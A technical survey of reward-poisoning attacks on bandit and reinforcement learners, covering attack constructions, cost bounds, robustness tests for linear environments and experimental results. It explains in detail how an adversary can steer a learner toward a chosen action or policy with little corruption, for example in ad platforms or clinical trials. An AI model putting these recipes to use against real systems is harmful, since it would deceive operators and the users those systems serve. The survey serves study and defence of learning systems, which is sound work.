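A strong adversary can take over a standard bandit learner by changing its rewards by a total amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) proved this for two popular algorithms, and later work extended the attack to learners whose algorithm the attacker doesn't know. Over a million rounds, the total change may be less than a hundredth of the reward the learner loses. In this setting, the learner has no verified rewards to check against.

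### Paying only when the learner deviates

The attacker wants the learner to choose a target action that isn't the best one. Jun and colleagues recommend that the attacker leave the target's reward alone and lower the rewards of all the other actions until each looks worse than the target. The attacker then changes rewards only when the learner deviates from the target, which a no-regret learner rarely does. If the attacker instead raised the target's reward until the target looked best, it would have to do so in nearly every round, because the learner would choose the target that often, and the total change would grow in proportion to T.

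The learner's own guarantee determines how rarely. Suppose there is one other action, whose true mean is Δ above the target's, and the attacker lowers its observed mean to g below the target's. To the learner this is an ordinary bandit in which the target is the best action, and each deviation adds g to its observed regret. If its clean regret is at most R in such a bandit, it deviates at most R/g times on average. Each deviation costs the attacker Δ + g, hence

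$$\text{expected attack cost} \;\le\; (\Delta + g)\,\frac{R}{g} \;=\; R\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{g}\right).$$

For a learner with regret of order log T, the amount of poisoning the attacker needs is therefore also of order log T, while the true reward the learner loses approaches ΔT. The formula implies that a learner with lower regret can be taken over with less poisoning.

Take two actions with rewards of 0 or 1 and means of 0.7 and 0.5, a million rounds, and the worse action as the target. The learner uses UCB (upper confidence bound), one of the two algorithms Jun and colleagues attacked. UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty to each action's observed average and chooses the action with the highest sum. In a common version, the bonus after N choices of an action is about $\sqrt{2\ln T/N}$. The learner loses interest in the better action once this bonus no longer makes up for the observed gap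 g, which happens after roughly

$$N \approx \frac{2\ln T}{g^2}$$

choices. This count is an approximation, since the real number varies with chance and with the version of the algorithm. It gives the following costs.

| Observed mean of the better action | Observed gap | Times the learner chooses it | Attack cost | True reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 2,760 | 830 | 199,400 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 307 | 150 | 199,900 |
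| 0 | 0.5 | 110 | 77 | 200,000 |

To lower the mean from 0.7 to 0.4, the attacker erases three out of every seven successes. A deeper cut requires less total corruption, because the corruption per deviation grows in proportion to the cut, while the number of deviations falls in inverse proportion to the square of the observed gap.

The hotel chain that wants to displace the shoe ad has less room to lower that ad's observed click rate, which starts at only 0.06 and can't fall below zero, so the observed gap is at most 0.04. By the same formula, the platform shows the shoe ad about 17,300 times in a million page views, and the chain has to erase about 1,040 clicks. The platform loses about 19,700 clicks. The chain still erases far fewer clicks than the platform loses, but the tradeoff is much worse for the chain than in the table.

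### What the attacker needs to know

The attacker in this calculation knows the true means. An attacker that doesn't know them could guess an amount A and subtract it from every reward except the target's. Jun and colleagues proved that this attack succeeds if A exceeds the largest gap between the target and any better action. If A is smaller than that gap, some other action still looks better than the target, and the learner settles on that one. If A is much larger than the gap, the attacker changes the rewards more than necessary.

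Their solution is to let the attacker learn the means along with the learner. It sees every true reward before altering it, so it can keep its own averages. They worked this out first for ε-greedy, an algorithm that usually chooses the action with the highest observed average but occasionally picks one at random. Whenever the learner picks an action other than the target, the attacker makes the smallest reduction that keeps this action's observed average below the target's by a safety margin. The margin allows for errors in the averages and shrinks as data accumulate. With K actions and noise of standard deviation σ, and with random picks that become rarer in proportion to 1/t, the total cost is, up to log log factors, of order

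$$\Big(\sum_i \Delta_i\Big)\log T + \sigma K\sqrt{\log T},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the amount by which action i truly exceeds the target, or zero if it doesn't. The attacker thus pays almost nothing extra for its initial ignorance.

In a simulation with two actions whose average rewards differed by 0.1, ε-greedy chose the worse action 6 times in 10,000 rounds without an attack and 9,994 times with one. Over ten million rounds, UCB chose the worse action 156 times without an attack and in all but two rounds with one. Jun and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use such methods to control which political news a site shows to a group of readers, or to steer most patients in a clinical trial towards one treatment.

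Both attacks require knowing the learner's algorithm, but the ACE attack in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) does not. The attacker estimates how far each action's mean reward exceeds the target's, adds the uncertainty of both averages, and subtracts the total from the reward whenever the learner chooses that action. If the averages are 0.72 for the action and 0.49 for the target, with uncertainties of 0.05 and 0.03, the attacker subtracts 0.31. With high probability, this pushes the action's mean below the target's. Liu and Shroff state that for any learner with regret of order log T, the total amount subtracted is also of order log T.

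The theorem needs some care because the size of the reduction changes as the estimates improve. The learner therefore faces drifting means, whereas a logarithmic regret bound normally assumes fixed ones. In simulations, the attack cost was small against all three algorithms tested, but against UCB it was much higher than the cost of the tailored attack by Jun and colleagues.

Some learners don't update after every round. A news site might collect clicks all day and retrain at night, which gives an attacker time to examine the stored rewards and calculate the smallest change that works. Liu and Shroff tested this on three algorithms, with five actions, 1,000 stored rounds and the worst action as the target. In all 1,000 attacks on each algorithm, the retrained learner would choose the target next with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Measured by the square root of the sum of squares,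 the changes were less than 10 per cent of the size of the stored rewards for ε-greedy, less than 2 per cent for UCB and less than 5 per cent for Thompson sampling, which chooses actions by drawing from its beliefs about each action's mean reward.

### One large change can replace many small ones

If altered rewards can take any value, the attacker in the example can set them well below zero. At an observed gap of about 5.3, the formula for N gives a single choice of the better action. One false reward of about −4.8, a change of about 5.5 from the true reward, would therefore keep UCB from choosing that action again in the million rounds. The required gap and the required change both grow as $\sqrt{\log T}$. Jun and colleagues proved that an attacker who knows T in advance can take over UCB by changing rewards by a total of order $K\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, with a contribution from the true gaps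 that doesn't grow with T.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) showed that the attacker doesn't need to know T. When the learner chooses a non-target action for the nth time, the attacker lowers that action's average reward to at least $3\sigma \times 1.1^n$ below the target's. This gap grows exponentially with n, while the bonus that could lead the learner to choose the action again grows only as $\sqrt{\log t}$. The learner therefore chooses each non-target action only on the order of log log T times, and the attacker's total change to the rewards is again of order $\sqrt{\log T}$, up to log log factors.

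Zuo also proved the first lower bounds on how much such attacks must change the rewards in total. A successful attack on UCB needs a total change of at least order $\sqrt{\log T}$, so the exponential schedule is close to the best possible. An attack on ε-greedy needs at least order $\Delta\log T$, because that algorithm makes about $\log T$ random picks regardless of what it has observed, and each random pick of the better action adds another good reward that the attacker has to cancel. UCB makes no random picks, and Zuo suggests that it may be the easiest of the popular algorithms to exploit.

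A company could block the single large change by rejecting impossible values, such as a click worth −4.8. In the example, this would raise the smallest total change needed for a constant-reduction attack from 5.5 to 77, which is little protection when the loss is 200,000.

### Learners built for adversarial rewards

An attacker can exploit the regret bounds of algorithms such as Exp3, which might seem more resistant, because those bounds apply to the observed rewards. Ma and Zhou (2023) proved this in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* for every learner with regret of order $T^\alpha$, where $1/2 \le \alpha < 1$. Exp3 has $\alpha = 1/2$. The drift that complicates the analysis of ACE is harmless here because the learner's guarantee also covers changing rewards.

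In this setting, altered rewards must stay between 0 and 1. In the easier case, the target action's true reward is always at least some positive constant ρ. The attacker changes the reward of every other action to 0 and leaves the target's reward alone. Each deviation from the target then adds at least ρ to the observed regret, which can't exceed a constant M times $T^\alpha$. The learner therefore deviates at most $MT^\alpha/\rho$ times on average, and since no reward changes by more than 1, the total change to the rewards is also at most $MT^\alpha/\rho$ on average.

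If the target sometimes earns 0, setting the other rewards to 0 doesn't make the target look better, so the attacker also has to change the target's reward. Ma and Zhou let the attacker raise it, when necessary, to a small minimum that falls over time. The minimum has to fall quickly enough to keep the total change to the rewards small, but slowly enough for the learner to distinguish the target from the other actions. For Exp3 the best choice is $t^{-1/4}$ in round t, which is 0.1 in round 10,000 and about 0.03 in round one million. With the best choice, the total change is of order $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$, or $T^{3/4}$ for Exp3.

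Their lower bound shows how much of this cost the attacker can't avoid. Exp3 starts with equal probabilities for its K actions and lowers an action's probability when its reward falls short of 1. A learning rate η determines how strongly it reacts. Ma and Zhou proved that the expected number of times it chooses an action a satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[N(a)] \ge \frac{T}{K} - \eta T L(a),$$

where L(a) is the expected total by which the observed rewards of a fall short of 1 in the rounds when the learner chooses it. If the true reward of a is always 1, the attacker has to create the whole shortfall, so L(a) is its cost. To make the learner abandon a, it must spend about 1/(ηK). With two actions, a million rounds and η = 0.001, that is 500.

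With η of order $T^{-\alpha}$, this implies that any attack that works against every learner with that regret rate needs a total amount of poisoning of at least order $T^\alpha$. The bound matches the easier case, but a gap remains for targets that may earn 0, between $\sqrt{T}$ and $T^{3/4}$ for Exp3. An attack tailored to one algorithm may need less poisoning than the bound, as the attacks on UCB do.

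The experiments showed a similar difference between the two cases. When the target earned 0.5 and the other action earned 1, Exp3 chose the target in 1.5 per cent of a million rounds without an attack and in 98.5 per cent with one. The attack changed the rewards by a total of about 14,500. When the target always earned 0, Exp3 chose it in 92.4 per cent of rounds under attack, but the changes totalled about 114,000. Even ExpRb, a version of Exp3 designed to tolerate corruption, chose the target in 98.3 per cent of rounds in the first case when Ma and Zhou configured it for total corruption of $\sqrt{T}$.

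Such an attack can succeed without violating a low-regret guarantee. Suppose two products each earn 1 in every round, and the seller of the second manipulates the system into always recommending it. The system has no regret, but the other seller loses every customer. Ma and Zhou make the same point for a target that is slightly worse. If its reward is lower by $1/\sqrt{T}$ in every round, always choosing it gives a total regret of only $\sqrt{T}$, which is no worse than Exp3's guarantee. Preventing favouritism therefore requires a guarantee about the choices themselves as well as one about regret.

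### Tasks with states

In a task with states, making the other actions look bad in the current step may not be enough, because one of them could lead to better states later and the learner would accept a low reward now to reach them. Rangi and colleagues (2022) solved this for episodic tasks by making the false reward so low that nothing later in the episode can make up for it. This attack requires unbounded rewards, but the attacker doesn't need to know the true rewards or transitions in advance.

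The attacker keeps a lower and an upper estimate of the mean reward of every state-action pair. When the learner deviates from the target policy at step h of an episode of H steps, the attacker replaces the reward with

$$\text{lower estimate for the target action} \;-\; \varepsilon \;-\; (H-h)\,(\text{highest upper estimate} - \text{lowest lower estimate}).$$

The last term covers the extreme case in which the deviation earns the highest possible reward in every remaining step and the target policy earns the lowest. Suppose an episode has 10 steps, all mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker has learned them accurately. If the learner deviates at step 3 from a target action with a mean reward of 0.5, then with ε = 0.1 the attacker reports a reward of 0.5 − 0.1 − 7 = −6.6.

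Every deviation now lowers the observed value by at least ε. A learner with clean regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ over T episodes can therefore deviate only on the order of $\sqrt{T}/\varepsilon$ times, and the attack cost is also of order $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms and powers of H. The square root appears because Rangi and colleagues consider learners with regret of that order. As in bandits, the attack cost is roughly the size of the learner's clean regret.

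The attacker does not need to learn how actions lead from one state to another. An earlier attack by Rakhsha and co-authors, which targeted many learners at once, estimated these transitions first and required an amount of tampering that grew in proportion to T. Rangi and colleagues avoid this by making each reduction larger than necessary, and they report that not knowing the environment increases the tampering by a factor of only $\sqrt{\log T}$. If altered rewards must stay between 0 and 1, a reward of −6.6 is impossible, and the attack fails in some environments.

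### The attack as a limit on every learner

The same idea shows that no learner can combine very low clean regret with protection against a strong adversary. In one environment, there is no attacker, and the two actions have mean rewards of 0.5 and 0.4. In another, the means are 0.5 and 0.7, but an attacker lowers the second action's observed mean to 0.4 whenever the learner chooses it. If rewards are 0 or 1, the observations have the same distribution in both environments, so the learner behaves the same way in both.

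If the learner's regret in the first environment is at most R, it chooses the second action at most R/0.1 times on average. The attack makes the second environment look the same to the learner, so it chooses this action just as rarely there, even though it is the best one. With R = 1,000 and a million rounds, the learner on average chooses it at most 10,000 times and loses at least 198,000. The attacker changes the reward by 0.3 each time, for an average total of at most 3,000. The mirror-image proof of Everitt and colleagues also uses two environments that a learner can't distinguish, but it doesn't count the amount of corruption. Here the attacker needs a total change of at most three times the bound on the learner's regret without an attack.

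He, Zhou and colleagues proved this for any number of actions in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022). In a linear contextual bandit, d numbers describe each action, such as an ad's price and category, and the mean reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. The available actions may change from round to round. Their theorem states that if a learner's expected regret without corruption never exceeds R, an attack cost of order R/d is enough to make its expected regret grow in proportion to T. Bogunovic and co-authors had proved the case d = 2 in 2021.

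The proof uses only d fixed actions and no noise. In the first environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1/4 and the others give 1/8. Each choice of another action adds 1/8 to the regret, so the learner makes at most 8R such choices on average. Since there are d − 1 other actions, the learner chooses at least one of them, say action 2, at most 8R/(d − 1) times on average. By Markov's inequality, it chooses action 2 fewer than 16R/(d − 1) times with probability at least 1/2.

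In the second environment, action 2 pays 3/8 and is the best. Whenever the learner chooses it, the attacker lowers the reward to 1/8 at a cost of 1/4, and it gives up after spending about 4R/(d − 1). This budget lasts for 16R/(d − 1) choices, and until it runs out the learner observes exactly what it would observe in the first environment. With a probability of at least one half, it therefore never discovers the truth, and its regret is at least

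$$\frac{1}{8}\left(T - \frac{16R}{d-1}\right).$$

With six actions, R = 5,000 and a million rounds, an attacker with a budget of 4,000 has at least a 50% chance of causing a loss of 123,000.

More actions help the attacker because the learner has to divide its exploration among them, and the attacker can exploit the one the learner explores least. But R usually rises with d as well. In linear contextual bandits, every learner has worst-case regret of at least order $d\sqrt{T}$, with or without corruption. An attacker can therefore make a learner that achieves this optimum suffer a loss proportional to T with total corruption of order $\sqrt{T}$, whatever the value of d.

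This is much more than the logarithmic amount of corruption needed to attack UCB. The two differ because He and colleagues let R stand for the learner's regret in its worst environment, although the argument uses only its regret in the first of the two environments. UCB's regret there is of order log T because the gap is large, and corruption of the same order is enough to make it fail. UCB is so efficient on easy problems because it soon stops checking actions that look bad, and the attacker exploits this.

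A weak adversary needs far more corruption to carry out this attack, because it would have to lower the better action's reward in every round. In the example with means of 0.5 and 0.7, that takes a corruption level of 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 300,000, compared with an attack cost of 3,000. He et al. note that against weak adversaries a learner can keep its regret near $d\sqrt{T} + dC$ without knowing the corruption level C in advance, so its performance declines gradually as C increases.

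### Buying tolerance with slower learning

Liu and Shroff's theorem covers only learners with logarithmic regret, so their conclusion that no bandit algorithm is immune to their attack is too strong if the attacker's budget is limited. A learner that accepts more regret when nobody attacks it can withstand a larger attack.

Suppose a learner tries each of two actions 10,000 times, then chooses the one with the higher observed total for the rest of the million rounds. With means of 0.7 and 0.5, the totals are about 7,000 and 5,000, so an attacker has to change the rewards by a total of about 2,000 to reverse the order. Without an attack, the learner loses 0.2 in each of the 10,000 trials of the worse action, which also comes to 2,000. If it tries each action 100,000 times instead, both figures rise to 20,000. UCB loses much less than this learner when nobody attacks it, but an attacker can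 take it over by changing the rewards by a total of 77.

He and colleagues proved that, up to logarithms, this is the best exchange rate available in linear contextual bandits. Their algorithm lets the designer choose an attack cost B to tolerate. As long as the actual cost stays below B, its regret is at most of order

$$d\sqrt{T} + dB.$$

If the attack cost exceeds B, the only remaining guarantee is the trivial one, a regret proportional to T. With d = 5 and a million rounds, the formula bounds clean regret at about 10,000 for B = 1,000 and about 55,000 for B = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Raising B from zero to $\sqrt{T}$, here 1,000, at most doubles the bound, because the second term is still no larger than the first. Beyond that, the bound grows roughly in proportion to B. By the two-environment theorem, a learner whose clean regret is of order dB can't tolerate an attack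 cost of higher order than B, so no algorithm can improve on this tradeoff by more than logarithmic factors.

The designer has to choose B before the run. Setting it too high lowers the learner's reward in every run without an attack, but the learner is protected only against attacks that stay within B. The ad platform would have to estimate how many clicks a competitor is willing and able to fake or erase over the whole run, and a wealthy competitor has good reason to keep that number secret.

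## When does the structure of the rewards make a cheap attack impossible?

A cheap attack, meaning one whose cost grows more slowly than T, is impossible if the attacker can't make the target policy look best while leaving the target's own rewards almost unchanged. Changes to the target's rewards make the cost grow too fast unless they shrink towards zero, as in Ma and Zhou's attack on Exp3, so the attacker must mainly change the rewards of other actions. In some environments, it can't lower those rewards far enough.

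### False rewards that cannot go below zero

In an ordinary bandit, a lower limit of 0 on rewards gives little protection, because an attacker can promote any target action with a mean reward above 0 by reporting 0 for every other action. In tasks with states, however, Rangi and colleagues proved that changing rewards alone can fail. In their model, altered rewards must stay between 0 and 1, and the attacker may change a reward only when the learner deviates from the target policy. They constructed an environment and a target policy for which no such attack works, even if the attacker knows the environment perfectly.

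In this example, each episode has two steps. In state $s_1$, the target action gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to state A, where the target action gives 0.1. An alternative action in $s_1$ leads to state B, where the target action gives 0.9. Other episodes start in $s_2$, where the target policy leads to B. To lower the reward in B, the attacker would have to alter it again every time one of these episodes gets there. The table gives the observed rewards of an episode that starts in $s_1$, if the learner takes the target action in the second step.

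| Choice in $s_1$ | Observed reward in $s_1$ | Reward in the next state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target action | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Alternative, attacker reports 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Alternative, attacker reports −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Even when the attacker reports the lowest permitted reward for the alternative, it still looks better than the target. The attack would succeed if false rewards could go below −0.3, because the target would then look best.

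The episodes that start in $s_2$ are essential, because without them the target policy would never visit B and the attacker could report 0 there as well. This would take little corruption, since the learner would reach B only by deviating. Rangi and colleagues' rule forbids it because the rule protects the target action's reward in every state, including those the target policy never visits. In their example, a learner that follows the target stays in whichever of two states it starts in. Staying in the first state is worth 0.5, and moving to the second is worth at least 0.6. If every episode began in the first state, an attacker who ignored the rule could report 0 throughout the second state and take over the learner with little corruption.

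An attacker who can also replace the learner's actions can overcome the lower limit on rewards. Replacing actions alone is not always enough, but Rangi and colleagues proved that combining it with false rewards works for any target policy whose actions have positive mean rewards. Whenever the learner deviates from the target policy, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. In the example, a learner that tries the alternative ends up in A and observes a total of 0.1. The attacker doesn't need to know the rewards or transitions. Against a learner with clean regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, the number of replaced actions and the total change to the rewards are both of order $\sqrt{T}$ divided by the smallest mean reward of any target action.

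### A limit on the size of each change

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who can change every reward, including those of target actions, by at most Δ each, with no limit on the total change. The learner uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, with ε-greedy exploration and a discount factor γ for later rewards.

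If every reward changes by Δ, the discounted total changes by

$$\Delta + \gamma\Delta + \gamma^2\Delta + \dots = \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Zhang and colleagues proved that the estimates eventually stay within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the true values, whatever the attacker does. The attacker can lower one estimate and raise another by at most that much each, so it can reverse the order of two actions only if their values differ by at most $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$.

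Let g be the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state, and let G be the largest amount by which the target policy's action falls short of the best one. The thresholds are as follows.

| Size of the largest change | Result | Threshold if γ = 0.9, g = 0.2 and G = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-\gamma)g/2$ | The learner eventually finds the best policy | 0.01 |
| Below $(1-\gamma)G/2$ | The attacker can't enforce the target in every state | 0.05 |
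| Above $(1+\gamma)G/2$ | The attacker can enforce the target in all but finitely many rounds | 0.95 |

The theorems don't settle the matter between 0.05 and 0.95. The upper threshold is $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ times the lower one. This factor is 19 here and 199 for γ = 0.99, so the undecided range is very wide for far-sighted learners.

The safety results are strong because they hold no matter how much the attacker changes the rewards in total. The feasibility result is less informative about cheap attacks. Zhang and colleagues measure cost by the number of rounds in which the learner's estimates disagree with the target, and their attack generally changes the target's own rewards too, so the total change grows in proportion to T. In a bandit, where γ = 0, their attacker can raise the target action's reward by half the gap and lower the better action's reward by the other half. A cheap attack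 has to lower the better action's reward by the whole gap, so it needs individual changes twice as large.

Zhang and colleagues recommend designing rewards so that the best action leads by a wide margin. This helps if the largest change the attacker can make is fixed. Multiplying all rewards by ten widens the margin, but it does not help if the attacker can then change them by ten times as much.

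Some attacks also take a long time to succeed. In a non-adaptive attack, the false reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state. The attacker then relies on the learner's random exploration to reach the states where it wants to teach the target action, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states, even in a simple chain. An adaptive attacker also observes the learner's current estimates. It can use false rewards to lead the learner to a state far from the start, teach it the target action there, and then move on to the next state without undoing what the learner was taught earlier.

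If the attacker cares about k states, the expected number of rounds in which the learner disagrees with the target is at most

$$\frac{m}{1-\varepsilon}\left[\,k\,n\,H + D\left(\frac{m}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k}\right].$$

Here n is the number of states, m is the number of actions, H is the longest possible episode, ε is the probability of a random action, and D is the expected number of steps between the two states farthest apart. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the factor raised to the power k is 20 for one state and 3.2 million for five. The adaptive attack is therefore fast only if the attacker cares about few states. It also requires larger single changes than the non-adaptive attack. The safety thresholds apply to both attacks.

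### Actions that resemble each other

Similarities between actions can protect a learner even if false rewards can be negative. Suppose a platform has three versions of a shoe ad, with prices of 40, 60 and 80 euros, and assumes that the click rate changes linearly with price. Its estimate for the 60-euro version is then always halfway between the other two, so that version can tie with them but never look strictly best. However, if the platform has plenty of genuine data on the 60-euro version, an attacker who erases clicks on the 40-euro version tilts the fitted line and makes the 80-euro version look better.

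Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, turned this idea into an exact test. In a linear bandit, an action with features x has a mean reward of $x\cdot\theta$, and the learner doesn't know the weights θ. In their example the actions are

$$x_1 = (0,1), \qquad x_2 = (1,2), \qquad x_3 = (-1,2),$$

and the true weights are (1, 1), which gives mean rewards of 1, 3 and 1. The attacker wants the learner to choose $x_1$.

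The learner is LinUCB, a version of UCB that fits the weights to all observed rewards. If a cheap attack worked, LinUCB would choose $x_1$ nearly always, and the genuine rewards of $x_1$ would outweigh all the false ones, so its estimate for $x_1$ would approach the true value, 1. LinUCB's estimates follow a linear rule even if the attacker's false rewards do not. Since $x_2 + x_3 = 4x_1$, the estimates for $x_2$ and $x_3$ must add up to about 4, and at least one of them must be about 2 or more. LinUCB would choose that action over $x_1$, which contradicts the assumption that the attack worked.

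Without $x_3$, the attack would be easy, because reporting rewards according to the weights (−2, 1) would leave the reward of $x_1$ at 1 and lower that of $x_2$ to 0. But the same weights would give $x_3$ a reward of 4.

In the general test, the attacker looks for false weights, within a size limit, that leave the target's reward unchanged and make every other action worse than the target by at least ε. The environment is attackable for that target if and only if the largest achievable margin, ε\*, is positive. When the attacker can achieve only a tie, as in the price example, the attack still fails against LinUCB. The algorithm's exploration bonus shrinks faster for the target than for the actions it rarely chooses, so it keeps returning to those actions.

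An ordinary bandit is the case where each action has its own feature. The attacker can then lower the reward of each non-target action separately, so every target is attackable as long as false rewards can go below the target's true mean. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier attacks on bandits succeeded in such environments.

An environment is intrinsically robust if at least one no-regret learner resists attack in it, so other learners may still fail there. Ordinary UCB ignores features and keeps a separate average for each action. In the example with three actions, an attacker could report low rewards for $x_2$ and $x_3$, and UCB would settle on $x_1$ after total corruption of order log T. LinUCB is protected because it correctly assumes that rewards are linear, and a designer who replaces it with UCB loses that protection.

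In an attackable linear bandit, the attacker needs to know only the target's true mean, not the true weights, because it replaces all other rewards. Wang and colleagues' attack first makes the target look best for about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds, so that the learner tries it often and reveals its true mean. The attacker then runs the test and, if the test succeeds, reports the calculated false rewards. Against LinUCB, the total change to the rewards is of order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithms. Against Robust Phase Elimination, an algorithm designed to tolerate corruption, a version with a shorter first stage needs a total change of order $T^{4/5}$. Over a million rounds, these totals are about 32,000 and 63,000, ignoring constants. A learner that checks for sudden changes in the rewards might detect the switch between the two stages, and Wang and colleagues leave that case open.

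### The test for tasks with states

In 2024, Balasubramanian and co-authors studied intrinsic robustness in combinatorial bandits, where the learner chooses a set of basic actions in each round. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues then extended the test to linear MDPs, where a vector φ(s,a) of d features describes each state-action pair. The mean reward at step h is $\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta_h$, and the probabilities of the next state are also linear in the features, so the value of an action, including later rewards in the episode, is linear in them too. An MDP with a finite table of states and actions is the special case in which each pair has its own feature.

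The attacker looks for false reward weights $\theta^\dagger_h$ that make the target policy π† better than every alternative by the largest possible margin ε. Writing $Q^\dagger_h$ for the value of an action at step h under the false rewards, if the learner follows the target policy afterwards, the convex program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise } \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to}\quad
& Q^\dagger_h(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q^\dagger_h(s,a) + \varepsilon, \\
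& \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta^\dagger_h = \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta_h, \\
& \|\theta^\dagger_h\| \le \sqrt{d}.
\end{aligned}$$

The inequality on the top line is the margin constraint. It applies at every step h, in every state the target policy visits at that step, and to every action a other than the target action. Because it compares values rather than immediate rewards, it covers actions that have low immediate rewards but lead to better states.

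The equality below it keeps the true rewards for the target policy's actions in every state that policy reaches, so the attacker alters no rewards while the learner follows it. The equality also severely limits the attacker, because any state-action pair whose features are a combination of the target's features at the same step must keep its true reward too.

The size constraint at the bottom prevents the attacker from inventing enormous rewards but allows negative ones, which matters in the two-step example. With false rewards between 0 and 1, the best margin in $s_1$ is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, so the environment is robust. Under the size constraint alone, the attacker could report −0.4 for the alternative and succeed. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues state that their theorem covers the example of Rangi and colleagues with ε\* = −0.1, but that value is correct only if a requirement that rewards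 stay between 0 and 1 replaces the size constraint. They also say that the program reproduces Zhang and colleagues' upper threshold if the constraint limits the size of each change instead. But Zhang and colleagues' attack alters the target's own rewards, which the equality constraint forbids.

By the theorem, the environment is attackable for the target policy if and only if ε\* > 0. The "if" direction is easy to prove. When ε\* is positive, the attacker reports rewards according to the false weights whenever the learner deviates from the target policy or enters a state that the policy never visits. The target policy then looks better than any deviation by at least ε\*, so a learner with regret R deviates at most R/ε\* times, as in the bandit attack.

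To prove the other direction, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues need only one no-regret learner that resists. They use LSVI-UCB, which works backwards from the last step of an episode. At each step it fits a linear formula to the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose ε\* is negative and an attack succeeds with false rewards that add up to only o(T). The learner then follows the target policy in nearly all episodes. If that policy visits some pair in a share p of episodes, the learner visits it at least pT/3 times with high probability when T is large. The false rewards therefore hardly affect the learner's estimates for such pairs, which approach the true values at the last step and, by induction, at every earlier one.

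The learner takes the target action only if that action's estimate plus bonus is at least as high as every alternative's. As T grows, the bonuses vanish, and in the limit the learner's estimates give the target its true values and give no alternative a higher value. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues convert these estimates into false reward weights that satisfy all the constraints with a margin of at least 0, which contradicts the assumption that ε\* is negative. They only briefly sketch the case ε\* = 0, but Wang and colleagues analyse the bonuses closely enough to settle it for linear bandits.

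Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe the resisting learner as vanilla LSVI-UCB, but their proof uses much stronger regularisation, a penalty that pulls the estimated weights towards zero. The standard penalty has a constant strength of 1, while theirs is $4HS\sqrt{dt}$ at episode t, where S is the number of states. The proof needs this so that the learner's reward estimates never violate the size constraint. The stronger penalty raises the bound on clean regret from order $\sqrt{T}$ to order $T^{3/4}$. For a million episodes, that is an increase from 1,000 to about 32,000, ignoring other factors. The bounds therefore suggest that the resisting learner learns more slowly than the standard algorithm.

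### Predicting which attacks succeed

Few realistic tasks are exactly linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used CTRL, an algorithm that learns features in which a task is approximately linear. Training involves randomness, so each run produces different features. The program classifies some of the resulting environments as attackable and others as robust. For each of three simulated control tasks, they collected 100 environments of each class and attacked a learner in every one for up to 20,000 episodes.

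The target policies came from agents trained on modified rewards. The attacker wanted a running robot to run backwards (Half-Cheetah), a car to climb the wrong hill (MountainCar), and a pendulum to stay at 90 degrees instead of upright (Pendulum). An attack counted as a success if the learner mostly showed the target behaviour at the end, for example if the robot's average speed was negative.

| Task | Attacks that succeeded in environments classified as attackable | Attacks that failed in environments classified as robust |
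|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

They also checked whether the attacker's cumulative changes to the rewards grew more slowly over time. They fitted a straight line to these changes over the first 500 steps and compared later changes with it. Growth slowed in every environment classified as attackable, and did not slow in 92 to 95 per cent of those classified as robust.

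The program predicts the results of these experiments well. But in environments classified as robust, the attack still produced the target behaviour in 7 to 12 per cent of cases, so the classification is not a guarantee when the features are approximate. The success and failure rates also come from the paper's own white-box attack, and a different attack might have worked where that one failed.

Half-Cheetah has one set of physical laws and one true reward, yet some learned versions of it are attackable and others are robust. The program classifies a set of features, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say there may be no guarantee for the original task. So even if a learned description of a robot passes the test, an engineer can't conclude that the robot is safe.

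Errors in the features are also the most harmful. In a separate experiment, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues generated artificial linear MDPs with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 features, and added noise before running the program. Even with strong noise in the reward weights, 98 per cent of the clearly attackable cases and all the clearly robust ones kept their classification, but only 60 per cent of the cases with ε\* between −0.1 and 0.1 did. Noise in the transition probabilities changed no classification. Noise in the features, which a designer has to learn from data in a realistic task, changed many classifications even at low levels.

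### Damage that intrinsic robustness does not prevent

Even in an exactly linear environment, an attack on a robust target may have a low cost. The theorem rules out costs that grow more slowly than T, but not a small cost per episode. In the two-step example, suppose only 1 episode in 100 starts in $s_2$. The attacker can lower the reward in B from 0.9 to 0.5 every time and report 0 for the alternative in $s_1$. That alternative then looks worth 0.5, less than the target's 0.6. Over a million episodes, the change in B costs about 4,000 for the 10,000 episodes that start in $s_2$, plus a small amount for deviations. The learner loses at least 0.3 in each of the other 990,000 episodes, or at least 297,000 in total. This environment still counts as intrinsically robust because the program accounts for whether the target policy visits B, but not how often.

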